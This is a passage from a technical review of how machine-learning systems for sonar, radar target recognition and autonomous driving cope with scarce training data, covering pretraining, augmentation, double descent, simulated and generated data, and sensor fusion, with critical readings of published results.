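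Dstl reports that the best systems of 2020 could distinguish five new classes of photograph with about 80% accuracy from five examples of each, and about 60% from one, compared with 20% for guessing. The new task must resemble the tasks used in training, and Dstl says the approach requires a large dataset from a similar distribution, which few sonar teams have. *Low-Shot Learning for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Classification* (Gerg, Lynch and Blanford, 2025) allows up to 100 targets per class and proposes pretraining on unlabelled images from a benchtop sonar instead.

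Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as flipped, rotated or zoomed versions, with the same labels. In the worked example, suppose that flipping an image along the sonar's direction of travel leaves each class average unchanged. If this assumption is correct, adding a flipped copy of every example cancels the part of the noise that reverses when flipped. If that part covers half of the dimensions, the copies help as much as doubling the number of original examples. With *a* = 2, 1,000 dimensions and 50 examples, the error falls from 21% to 14%.

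Flipping the image the other way is riskier, because acoustic shadows always fall away from the sonar. If this flip reverses components that make up half of the signal's squared length, the copies cancel those components too, and the error rises to 28%. In practice, the error would probably rise less, because a neural network could learn both versions separately. Even good augmentation cannot supply conditions missing from the dataset. For example, flipping an image of a mine on sand does not show how a mine looks on another type of seabed.

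### Twelve augmentations on sonar images

Moore, Vetaw and Malof (2026), in *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, tested twelve augmentations on about 37,000 synthetic aperture sonar patches, 1,660 of which contained targets. They used two large networks pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and Swin-Base is a transformer, which learns how strongly to relate different parts of the image to one another.

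Their main measure was average precision, which is the precision averaged over every level of recall when all the patches are ranked by the network's score. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the percentage of patches that contain targets.

Zooming in and out helped most, raising Swin's average precision from 74.8% to 84.7%. This is surprising because an object's size in a sonar image is real information, and zooming destroys some of it. Perhaps zooming kept the network from relying on the exact sizes of a few training targets. Adding three more augmentations raised the score only to 86.3%.

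The same four augmentations together lowered ResNet's average precision from 29.6% to 28.0%, although zoom alone raised it to 44.6%. ResNet also did much worse with artificial speckle and with Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Moore, Vetaw and Malof had tuned every augmentation on Swin, so tuning them separately for ResNet might have helped. They also split the patches at random rather than by location, so the results do not show which augmentations help on an unfamiliar seabed.

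### Double descent

The traditional advice for a small dataset is to use a small network, because a large one can memorize the noise. A pattern called double descent complicates this advice. As a model gets larger, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which it can only just fit every training example, and then falls again.

Fitting a straight-line formula with *p* adjustable weights to *n* examples shows why. When *p* = *n*, usually only one set of weights fits every example exactly, and the weights may have to be extreme to match the noise. When *p* is larger, many sets fit exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which spreads the noise thinly. If the inputs are random and bell-shaped and the labels have noise of variance σ², the noise adds this much to the average squared error on new examples:

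- σ²*p* / (*n* − *p* − 1) when *p* is less than *n* − 1
- σ²*n* / (*p* − *n* − 1) when *p* is more than *n* + 1

With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² at 50 weights, 24σ² at 95, 25σ² at 105, σ² at 200, and 0.11σ² at 1,000. These figures leave out errors in learning the signal. A model with too few weights misses some of the signal, and one with far too many can shrink the signal along with the noise.

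Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces it with simple linear models and argues that large models work when training gives them a soft preference for simple solutions. Wilson fitted curves with up to 15 powers of the input and penalised higher powers more heavily. At every training set size, these curves did at least as well as a quadratic curve or the same flexible curve without that penalty.

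A bound in the same paper makes "simple" precise. If *C* bits are enough to write down the trained model, then with probability 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

The number of parameters does not appear in the guarantee. A huge network can have a small *C* if its weights compress well, or if they differ little from a starting point that engineers chose before seeing the *n* examples, such as a pretrained network. For most small datasets, the guarantee is far too loose to use. Even with 37,000 independent images, keeping the added term below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would require a description of no more than about 130 bytes.

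In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) question how much double descent matters in practice. They say that engineers who use proper regularization (measures that discourage complicated fits, such as stopping training early) should not expect the peak. The peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Double descent therefore weakens the case against large networks without showing that a larger one will help.

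### Larger networks on three seabeds

Moore and colleagues cite double descent as their reason for trying large networks on sonar, where most recent researchers had used small ones. They tested six designs in 14 variants, with 22 to 303 million parameters. They held out each of the three locations in turn for testing and averaged the results. They resampled the patches so that each location had about 18,500, with seven targets for every 30 pieces of clutter.

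Average precision rose from 79.9% with the smaller ResNeXt to 89.5% with the larger one. All 14 variants beat two small networks from earlier sonar papers, which scored 55.4% and 57.0%, though one variant beat the better of the two by only 0.2 points. The table shows the scores for the smallest and largest versions of each design at each stage.

| Design (millions of parameters) | From scratch | With ImageNet pretraining | After further tuning |
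|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (24 → 58) | 57.4 → 54.4% | 67.8 → 74.4% | 79.5 → 82.5% |
| ResNeXt (23 → 58) | 57.6 → 53.2% | 74.8 → 71.4% | 79.9 → 89.5% |
| ConvNeXt (28 → 88) | 19.4 → 19.7% | 49.7 → 78.6% | 57.2 → 84.4% |
| ViT (22 → 303) | 50.7 → 54.0% | 52.0 → 63.0% | 67.6 → 67.1% |
| Swin (28 → 87) | 57.1 → 52.2% | 57.6 → 75.9% | 73.3 → 84.7% |
| HiViT (37 → 78) | 53.6 → 54.7% | 53.7 → 57.5% | 67.9 → 69.8% |

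Without pretraining, the larger version was worse in three of the six designs and at most 3.3 points better in the others. None of the networks did much better than the two small ones from earlier papers, and ConvNeXt scored no better than a random ranking would on a set where 19% of the patches were targets. With pretraining, the larger version was better in five of the six designs, probably because the larger networks had learned better features from the photographs and could use them in the sonar task.

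This is not good evidence of double descent. Even the smallest of the 14 variants had nearly 600 parameters per training image, so all of them were probably well past the peak in error. If size alone caused the second fall in error, it should also have helped the networks trained from scratch.

ResNeXt, which produced the headline result, was the only design whose larger version did worse after pretraining. The larger version overtook the smaller one only when the team tuned its regularization. They adjusted weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and DropPath, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and then tried augmentation. The size of the gain also depends on the measure. F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), rose only from 88.9% to 90.0%. The two larger ResNets had slightly higher F1 scores than ResNeXt but average precision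 of about 83%, so ResNeXt's average precision of 89.5% seems unusually high, and the experiment is worth repeating.

The team tried nine combinations of weight decay and DropPath and chose between them by average F1 on the same held-out locations used for the final scores, which makes those scores too optimistic. If all nine were equally good and luck typically moved each score by two points, the best would still look about three points better than average. The bias affects all the designs, so it casts more doubt on the scores than on large differences between networks.

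Three locations are also a small sample, since one of two equally good networks would win at all three by chance a quarter of the time. The scores also depend on the artificially high proportion of targets. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on this mix raises a false alarm on about 2.3% of clutter. With one target for every 159 other patches, as in the team's validation data, its precision would be about 20%.

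The study also compared sources of pretraining data, using two sizes each of ResNet and ViT, a standard vision transformer. ImageNet was best for all four networks. For the larger ResNet in this comparison, average precision was 54.4% when trained from scratch, 65.5% after radar pretraining and 73.7% after ImageNet pretraining. The larger ViT did slightly worse after pretraining on medical ultrasound than with no pretraining. Moore and colleagues suggest that ImageNet did best, although its photographs look less like sonar than radar and ultrasound images do, because it is far larger and more varied and because researchers have put more effort into ImageNet models. They could not separate these explanations because they downloaded weights from different projects.

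### Pretraining on sonar itself

Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mine-JEPA*, pretrained a network on the sonar images they wanted it to classify. They used the public side-scan mine-detection set, which has only 1,170 images, and cut these into about 153,000 overlapping patches. Without using labels, they trained the network to describe altered copies of the same patch alike. A network could do this perfectly by giving every patch the same description, so the loss has two parts:

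loss = (1 − λ) × disagreement between copies + λ × departure from a bell curve

The second part makes the descriptions of different patches spread out like a multidimensional bell curve. The team then fine-tuned the network on 891 labelled patches to tell mine-like objects, other objects and plain seabed apart, and tested it on 110. They compared it with DINOv3, a foundation model pretrained on 1.7 billion images. The table gives F1 averaged over the three classes and ten random seeds.

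| Starting weights | Pretraining on sonar | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.557 |
| Random | real patches, alterations designed for photographs | 0.312 |
| Random | real patches, alterations designed for sonar | 0.725 |
| ImageNet | none | 0.739 |
| ImageNet | real patches | 0.799 |
| ImageNet | real and synthetic patches | 0.820 |
| DINOv3 | none | 0.810 |
| DINOv3 | real patches | 0.706 |
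| DINOv3 | real and synthetic patches | 0.677 |

The choice of alterations made a very large difference. Standard recipes for photographs change hues and invert bright tones, because a car can be any colour. In these sonar images, colour represents the strength of the echo, so the same changes scramble the signal. Pretraining with them gave worse results than no pretraining.

Mine-JEPA's lead over DINOv3, 0.820 to 0.810, is too small to mean much. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.018 for Mine-JEPA and 0.025 for DINOv3, so the gap is about as large as its standard error. Accuracy was 83.8% against 83.4%, a difference of less than half a patch out of 110. With only two classes, mine and non-mine, F1 was 0.935 against 0.922 on a test set of 86 patches. A different set of patches could easily move either score by several points.

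Mine-JEPA also had an advantage, because its pretraining patches came from all 1,170 images, including the test images. It was given no test labels, but it could adapt to the appearance of the test seabed. A navy could do the same by pretraining on a new survey before searching it for mines, so the score is relevant to that use. However, it does not measure how well the network would handle images that were not used in pretraining.

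A tie is still a useful result with so few sonar images. A version with 5.5 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the DINOv3 model, scored 0.814 and could suit underwater robots with limited computing power.

Further training on sonar lowered DINOv3's performance by 10 to 13 points, far more than the gap between DINOv3 and Mine-JEPA. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the extra training distorted features that were already good. However, they ran these tests with λ = 0.02, and raising λ to 0.1 improved Mine-JEPA by 4.3 points, so a better-tuned recipe might have harmed DINOv3 less.

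### Are photographs or sonar images the better start?

The two sonar studies are both consistent with learning general features from photographs and then adapting them with sonar images. Moore and colleagues found that photographs were the best pretraining data, but they compared photographs with radar and ultrasound and did not try pretraining on sonar. In Mine-JEPA, sonar images helped, and the best version began with ImageNet weights, which were learned from photographs. Photographs alone gave 0.739 and real sonar patches alone gave 0.725, while the two together gave 0.799 after tuning.

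Pretraining can also help in passive sonar, which listens for sounds instead of sending out pulses. *Benchmarking Transfer Learning in Passive Sonar* (2025) found that networks pretrained on other audio and fine-tuned on 10% of the sonar data could outperform networks trained from scratch on all of it.

The results in *Selection of Pre-training Datasets for Sonar Image Classification* (Steiniger, Quinones Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) are harder to reconcile with the rest. With 129 side-scan sonar training images in five classes, ImageNet weights helped only one of five standard networks. The best network trained from scratch had a balanced accuracy (average recall across classes) of 39%, compared with 35% for the best network with ImageNet weights. Pretraining on 7,129 fetal ultrasound images helped four of six networks, but no pretraining dataset helped all six.

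Choosing a source by its similarity to sonar did not work well either. ImageNet was closest to sonar on one of the team's two similarity measures and radar was closest on the other, while the fetal images were fairly distant on both.

These rankings are weak evidence, because guessing would have given 20% and the best result was 42.5%. The team also fine-tuned for only 20 passes through 129 images, or 2,580 image presentations, compared with about 1.5 million in the study by Moore and colleagues. That may not have been enough to adapt features learned from photographs. Even so, the results show that ImageNet weights are not always a safe choice for very small datasets.

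### A vision-language model on radar images

Vision-language models learn from text and from far more images than ImageNet contains. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one with over 7 billion parameters to name 11 kinds of target. They used 3,112 radar images, fewer than 300 of each kind.

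They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a small correction, *BA*, that is added to it. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 4,096, together they contain only 65,536. In total, the team trained 4.2 million numbers, about 0.06% of the model.

After two passes through the data, the model was 96.8% accurate. The best version saved during training reached 98.2%, but the team chose it by its test score. When they trained the model to write a short caption for each image, it averaged 97.7% over three runs.

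As in other work on MSTAR, high accuracy does not prove that the model recognized the vehicles. Most of its errors involved two types, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. These were the only two whose images Ramirez and colleagues had converted to JPEG themselves, and both came from a different site than most of the others. They suspect that the model learned to recognize traces of the file conversion or the site.

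The model's knowledge of language helped little. The training captions said whether each vehicle had wheels or tracks, yet when the team asked "Is this vehicle wheeled or tracked?", the model nearly always produced a complete caption. Low-rank adaptation had left the original weights unchanged, but the small correction it added was enough to override the model's ability to answer a simple question.

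### When borrowing pays

The worked example gives a rough idea of how good pretrained features must be. Suppose a pretrained network reduces the 1,000 numbers for each object to 50 features, which keep a fraction *f* of the signal's squared length. A classifier trained on these features has much less noise to average out, but its lowest possible error is higher because some of the signal is lost. With *f* = 0.9, 50 examples and *a* = 2, the error falls from 21% to 4.7%. The table shows the smallest *f* at which using the pretrained features lowers the error.

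| Training examples | Error from scratch | Fraction *f* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 30% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 95% |

Fifty directions chosen at random would keep about 5%. Mediocre features can therefore help a team with 50 examples but hold back a team with 5,000. Fine-tuning reduces this penalty because the network can recover some of what the features left out. Only independent examples count, which may be why photographs helped so much with 37,000 sonar patches from only two locations.

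Pretrained features still need labelled examples to connect them to the target. On Zhang's SCTD 3.0 dataset, a detector pretrained on everyday photographs scored an average precision of 90.6% on cones at the higher sonar frequency. It scored 36.2% on cylinders with resonant echoes, which had 39 instances, and zero on cubes, which had two. The number of examples was not the only factor. At the lower frequency, spheres scored lowest, at 42.3%, which Zhang attributes to their blurred shadows and resemblance to other bright spots on the seabed.

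Pretraining can also improve results in new places without making them good. It raised the larger ResNet's average precision on unseen seabeds from 54% to 74%, but the network pretrained on photographs in Shaya's radar study was only 23% accurate in new scenes. Zhang's dataset includes a direct test of domain change, in which models are trained at one sonar frequency and tested at the other, but the paper gives no scores for it.

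Pretraining is most likely to help when the source dataset is large and varied, the features learned from it remain useful for the new sensor, and the small dataset has at least some examples of every class. No published measure of similarity between datasets reliably predicts whether pretraining will help with sonar. A team can find out by training the same network from scratch, after pretraining on photographs, and after pretraining on photographs and then unlabelled sonar, and comparing all three on data from a location not used for training or tuning. This test requires data from at least two locations.

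## Can simulated data replace the missing examples?

A pretrained model still needs a few labelled examples of every class, and some targets have none. A navy may know a new type of mine only from photographs, and no developer can film a car hitting a child. Engineers therefore make artificial examples in three main ways.

A physics simulator uses the shapes and materials in a scene to calculate what a sensor would record. A generative model produces new images that resemble the recordings it was trained on. Editing changes part of a real recording, for instance by adding snow or another car. Autonomous driving researchers now often use generative models for this editing.

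### Making a simulated radar dataset

In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles in five steps:

1. They took one 3D computer model of each vehicle from the internet and gave its surfaces generic materials.
2. They chose three depression angles and a viewpoint every half degree around the vehicle, which makes 21,600 images.
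3. A simulator calculated the echo. One program, Salsa, follows virtual rays through up to five bounces. An older one, MOCEM, searches the 3D model for plates and corners that return strong echoes, and calculates each contribution with a formula.
4. Software blurred the ideal image to the resolution of the real radar and added thermal noise.
5. The program already knew which vehicle it had drawn, so every label was correct and free.

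Both programs approximate radio waves because exact calculations would take too long for thousands of images. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Salsa can produce all 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. Placing the rays closer together increased the time to seven hours without improving recognition.

### How many real images is a simulator worth?

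For a rough estimate using the worked example, suppose the simulated classes centre on **u** + **e** and its negative, where **e** is a systematic error at right angles to the true signal **u**, with strength *b* = |**e**|/*s*. With unlimited simulated images, **e** does as much harm as a misleading background of strength *b* in a new place. In the error formula for *n* real examples, *b*² replaces *d*/*n*, so the simulated images are as useful as *d*/*b*² real examples. With 1,000 dimensions and *a* = *b* = 2, that is 250 real examples and an error of 7.9%. Switching to the simulator would therefore help a team with 50 real examples, whose error is 21%, but not a team with 5,000, whose error is already 2.5%.

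More images from the same simulator cannot reduce *b*, but images from a second simulator might. If two simulators have equally large but unrelated errors, mixing their images halves *b*² and doubles the images' worth, but it does not remove any error the simulators share.

### Randomization and adaptation

Domain randomization randomly varies the properties of a simulation that engineers cannot know in advance. Like pasting vehicles onto varied backgrounds, this discourages a network from using the ground as a shortcut. Engineers hope that real images will fall within the range of the simulated ones.

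In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) changed the ground brightness and texture, radar resolution, noise level and vehicle position of every simulated image on each pass through the training set. They also erased some of the vehicle's brightest points and used adversarial training, which makes the small change to each image that most increases the network's error. The table shows accuracy on measured MSTAR images as they added each technique.

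| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 19–24% |
| Random shifts in vehicle position added | 26–43% |
| Full domain randomization added | 50% |
| Adversarial training added | 67% |
| Larger network | 73% |
| Predictions averaged over ten networks and 20 shifted copies of each image | 75% |

The ranges in the first two rows reflect the different fixed ground brightnesses the team tried. Full randomization improved on the worst choice by 25 points but on the best by only seven. Much of its value therefore comes from not having to guess which brightness will work best.

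Domain adaptation uses measured images alongside simulated ones. *IRASNet* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a network trains on both and learns the features they share. Another form trains a second network to make simulated images look like measured ones. Two earlier studies cited by Camus and colleagues reached nearly 95% accuracy this way, but the method did not work on vehicle types missing from the second network's training data. Adaptation is therefore least useful for targets with no measured images, which are the main reason to use simulation.

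Methods that need no measured images are called domain generalization. Randomization is one of them, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) refines it by using statistics to separate the vehicle from the ground and varying each on its own.

### Why SAMPLE is an easy test

Much of this research uses SAMPLE, a dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that pairs measured MSTAR images with simulated copies. The public version has 1,345 pairs covering ten vehicle types. Its makers wanted to remove every avoidable difference between the measured and simulated images so that researchers could study the differences that remained, as they explain in *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*. The radar's wavelength was only about three centimetres, so even a small hatch could change the echo. The makers therefore used photographs and notes from the original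 flights to match the doors, hatches and equipment of each computer model to those of the individual vehicle the radar had recorded.

An army looking for enemy tanks would not have such photographs, and the tanks might have turned their turrets or carry different fuel barrels. SAMPLE is also easy in two ways unrelated to the 3D models. It covers only viewing directions between 10 and 80 degrees, which leaves out the front, side and rear views. Each measured image was also shifted to line up with its simulated partner, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

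In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on measured ones. One of their recipes averaged 91%. Camus and colleagues then undid the alignment and added other variants of two vehicles to the test. The same recipe's score fell to 48%, and the best of the ten recipes they tried scored 49%. Adding random shifts during training raised the best score to 66%, although most of the simulated vehicles still matched the real ones exactly.

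The best of those recipes reached only 54% with computer models from the internet and views from all directions, even with random shifts. The computer models had obvious faults. The bulldozer's blade was raised, while the real one had rested on the ground, and one truck was 40 centimetres too long. The team's own method handled these errors much better, reaching 75%.

Results can also depend heavily on a network's random starting weights. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a network on 806 simulated SAMPLE images, each with different starting weights. Without added noise, accuracy on measured images was only 11 to 26%, compared with 10% for guessing. Very heavy noise raised the average to 79%, but individual networks ranged from 70 to 87%. On 114 images from a steeper angle, the average was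 54% and the range was 11 to 96%.

Rainey and colleagues chose the noise level by comparing accuracy on measured images, some of which were also in the final test. A team that had only simulated images could not have chosen the noise level this way, or known which of the 50 networks to use.

### Combining simulators and varying the ground

The 2025 and 2026 studies again used internet models, along with improved versions of the 2022 training method. They tested on measured MSTAR images from all directions. The first three rows below come from Camus, Houssay and colleagues, and the rest come from the *Fast Generation* paper.

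| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.6% |
| Salsa | 86.4% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together | 87.9% |
| Salsa, no reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Salsa, flat ground | 79.4% |
| Salsa, best of nine rough grounds | 86.4% |
| Salsa, all nine rough grounds, five networks averaged | 87.0% |

MOCEM and Salsa used the same vehicle models and materials, so the gap of nearly six points comes from how they calculate the echo. Combining them added only 1.6 points, or about 50 of the 3,203 test images. The algebra above would predict a small gain, because the two programs share vehicle models and many approximations. The combined set was also twice as large, which may account for part of the improvement. Many of the remaining errors came from confusing similar tanks. The networks labelled 20% of T72 images as T62s, and counting the two as one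 class would raise accuracy to 92%.

The ground affected accuracy more than the second simulator did. Radio waves bounce between a vehicle and the soil around it, and leaving out these reflections lowered accuracy by about 8.5 points compared with the best rough ground. Accuracy also varied between 82 and 86% depending on the shape of the roughness. For the last row, the team used Salsa to simulate every view on many different surfaces, producing 648,000 images in less than four hours.

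Tests on MSTAR cannot measure the full benefit of this variety because all its vehicles stood in one field, so the team made simulated test sets with different types of ground. Networks trained on one type scored about four points lower on the other types than networks trained on all nine.

An accuracy of 88% after training on simulations is not directly comparable with the 99% that networks reach after training on measured MSTAR images. Shaya showed that those networks can use the grass around each vehicle to identify it, and a network trained only on simulations has no images of that field to learn from. The 2022 study offers a fairer comparison. A network trained on measured images of one T72 variant was 93% accurate on that variant and 72% accurate on the others, while the network trained on simulations was 77% accurate across all T72 variants. For the BMP-2, the corresponding figures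 were 80%, 68% and 80%. The two networks had different designs and the comparison covers only two vehicles, so it is suggestive at best. It does fit the idea that a varied simulation can be as useful as measurements of the wrong variant.

All these scores come from one test set that the team has used for years, and the team chose settings such as the ray spacing by their accuracy on MSTAR. Camus, Houssay and colleagues say they got similar results with another radar and other targets in a blind trial, where the people making the simulations had never seen the test images. They give no figures for it, but a blind trial is the right way to check whether the scores depend on tuning to one test set.

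### Learned generators for missing angles

Generative models can also fill gaps between real radar images. *PriSAR* (2026) trains one on measured images of aircraft taken every ten degrees around the compass, then uses 3D models to guide it to generate the views halfway between. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) tests a similar generator with four types of light aircraft and 6,666 measured images, mostly from angles missing from the training set. It trains a classifier on both real and generated images, then tests the classifier only on real ones.

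These gaps are small compared with the 15 to 45 degrees of depression angle that caused the networks in Shaya's study to fail. The measured images in both papers also come from a single airport, Yaocheng in China, so even a perfect score would not show whether the generated images help at another airport.

### Editing recorded drives

A recording from a car shows only what happened on the path the car took, not what the cameras would have recorded if it had swerved. A driving world model is a generative model that produces such views, given instructions such as a new path for the car. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a two-billion-parameter model meant to create training data and serve as an interactive simulator. The model draws on general video as well as driving footage because general video is more varied, though it lacks labels for road layout and objects. *Video Generation Models as World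 Models* (2026) reports that another model, GAIA-3, can replay a real drive with the car on a different path and adjust the rest of the scene to match.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, aim the editing at a detector's weaknesses. They use nuScenes, a public set of 20-second drives filmed with six cameras. In each round, they find the 75 validation scenes where the detector does worst and look for training scenes with a similar layout and motion. An AI agent then changes the weather in those training scenes or adds objects such as pedestrians. An image editor paints each object, and a second model locates the result and fits a new 3D box to it, so the label matches what was drawn. A video generator turns the edited frame into a clip, and the detector trains on the clips and the real data.

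Mean average precision, which averages the scores of all object classes, rose to 46.0% on real validation images. A baseline that replayed existing scenes scored 41.9% with about twice as many synthetic frames, so the gain did not come from using more synthetic data. However, the validation set has only 150 scenes, and the team used it both to choose what to generate and to measure the improvement. The agent never edited those scenes, but it generated data to improve the detector's results on them. The gain would probably be smaller on scenes that were not used to choose the synthetic data.

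Extra training can also make generated data look more useful than it is. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, point out that earlier studies often trained first on generated data and then on real data, which doubled the number of training passes. A detector given the same number of passes on real data alone scored 38.4%, better than the 35.4 to 38.1% reported with data from five earlier generators.

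Zeng and colleagues' method inserts 3D objects into recorded scenes at chosen positions. Adding 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones raised mean average precision from 34.5% to 36.1%. When training lasted twice as long, the gain shrank to 0.3 points. *InstaDrive* (2026) reports a gain of 3.6 points from generated video on a broader measure, the nuScenes detection score. Zeng and colleagues gained 3.5 points on that measure by training longer on real data alone.

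### Scenes based on real crashes

*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used crash records to make the other cars in a simulation behave more realistically. Earlier generators, such as CAT and SEAL, took a recorded scene and redirected one car to threaten the car being trained. The redirected car often drove straight at it, which few real drivers do.

The team started with about 1,000 accident videos from fixed cameras and kept 144 crashes. Software estimated the paths of the vehicles, and people labelled how 385 road users had behaved. A network, trained first on ordinary driving and then on these crashes, learned to place similar behaviours close together. For each new scene, a generator proposed 32 paths for the other car. The system kept the six that came closest to the car being trained, then chose the one most like known unsafe driving.

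The table shows how often driving agents reached their goal, crashed or left the road, averaged over seven simulated tests.

| Training scenes | Success | Crash | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, unmodified | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash records | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash records | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

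Stoler and colleagues report an average relative gain in success rate of 9.2%, or three to four percentage points. Using the crash records hardly changed the crash rate. It mainly kept agents from swerving off the road, perhaps because they no longer had to dodge such unrealistic attacks. Success rates often varied by several points between training runs, and even the best agent failed more than half the time. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it did not directly test performance on real roads.

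Industrial developers publish less. Mobileye describes a simulator, Genario, that creates photorealistic scenes based on weaknesses found by its data-mining tool, Meteor. If the driving system misses a certain kind of debris, Genario can vary the object's size, shape and position, and show it at night or in rain, snow, fog or glare. This is a sensible use of simulation because each scene targets a known failure. However, the only account of Genario is the company's own, and it includes no measured reduction in errors on real footage.

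### Hazards that nobody put in

The main objection to all these methods is that a simulator can produce more examples of known hazards but adds little about those its makers left out. Someone has to supply the debris, the snow and the rules for how light or radio waves behave. SAMPLE's makers list several things missing from their own simulation, including rocks, plants, dents and dirt. The 8.5-point drop without ground reflections shows how much one missing sensor effect can reduce performance. Generative models have a similar limit because their output comes from their training data. If that data doesn't include the way a wet lens scatters headlights, the model can't reliably reproduce it.

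Supporters of simulation reply that familiar elements can combine in ways nobody has listed. A computer can search huge numbers of these combinations for failures. The crash study partly supports this. Its driving agents succeeded in 56% of ordinary recorded scenes, but in only 32 to 42% once a generator had redirected a single car, and nobody had listed those failures in advance. Training on redirected cars also cut crashes from 39% to about 30%, even without crash records. The gains on real images in *DriveDreamer-RSI* also support the argument, since its agent only changed the weather and added objects.

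None of these studies checked whether the failures found by recombination also happen on the road. The search also covers only what the simulator can represent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count an error as reproducible if Meteor can name its scenario, and Mobileye deliberately sets aside "black swan" events, which are combinations too unusual to recur. This keeps training focused, but hazards that Meteor can't name get no simulated examples.

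Recombination helps least when the simulator omits a sensor effect. No search through a version of Salsa that lacked ground reflections would have revealed that they mattered. Testing on real MSTAR images showed the researchers how much leaving them out hurt performance. Camus, Houssay and colleagues conclude that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and checking the trained network than for training it. A team with a few dozen real images of a rare target may do best to keep most of them for those two uses.

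## How can noise be reduced, and what can physics supply?

Simulation gives a network more examples. Engineers can also get more information from each real example by removing some of its noise or by using known physics to narrow what the signal can look like. The simplest way to reduce noise is to measure the same thing several times and average the results.

If *k* measurements have independent noise, averaging divides the noise variance by *k*. If any two of them have correlation *r*, the formula behind effective sample size gives

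remaining share of the noise variance = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

Averaging ten measurements whose errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.2 reduces the variance to 28% of the original, compared with 10% if the errors were uncorrelated. Adding more measurements cannot reduce it below 20%, because they all share part of the noise.

Averaging several looks at a new object lowers the error floor, which extra training examples cannot do. In the earlier two-class example with *a* = 1, the floor was 16%. Ten independent looks at each object would cut it to 0.08%. If the looks were correlated with *r* = 0.2, ten would cut it only to 2.9%, and unlimited looks to 1.3%.

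How strongly noise is correlated between measurements depends on its source. Electronic noise in a radar receiver changes from pulse to pulse, so averaging removes most of it. Speckle depends on the target's surfaces and the radar's position, so pulses sent from the same place produce the same speckle. The radar has to change its angle or frequency to get a new sample. A second sonar pass is more useful at right angles to the first, because the echoes and shadows change. Averaging ten video frames reduces the random noise in each pixel but doesn't remove a raindrop on the lens. At ten frames a second, collecting them also takes a second, during which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres.

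### Sensors that fail for different reasons

Sensor fusion, which combines different kinds of sensor, can lower *r*. Suppose a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. But if heavy rain blinds both in 0.1% of cases, the rate is at least one in 1,000, however well they work in dry weather.

Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) list glare and dead pixels for cameras, weakening lasers and scattering in fog for lidar, and "ghost" targets for radar, caused by signals that bounce off several surfaces. They also found little research on simultaneous faults in several sensors, the kind that most limits the benefit of fusion. Their software can add 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded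 data, but they have not yet measured how much each one harms detection.

Waymo argues that safe driverless service at scale needs lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures shape and distance, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Detailed maps add information when visibility is poor. Waymo's chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says the sensors are complementary and "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He considers cameras alone reasonable for driver assistance, but expects their safety gains to level off below what full autonomy requires.

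Tesla relies on cameras. Contrary Research quotes Elon Musk's 2021 argument that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution. On this view, cameras already capture enough information, and the remaining problem is extracting it. Musk also says extra sensors add risk. In a post quoted by Electrek (2025), he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Electrek also reported that Tesla's engineers had tried to persuade him to keep radar.

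Distance is hard to judge from camera images. A network can learn to infer it from perspective and shading, but an adult 50 metres away can look much like a child 25 metres away. Leaf Jiang, whose company sells a rival method that triangulates between cameras, gave this example in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

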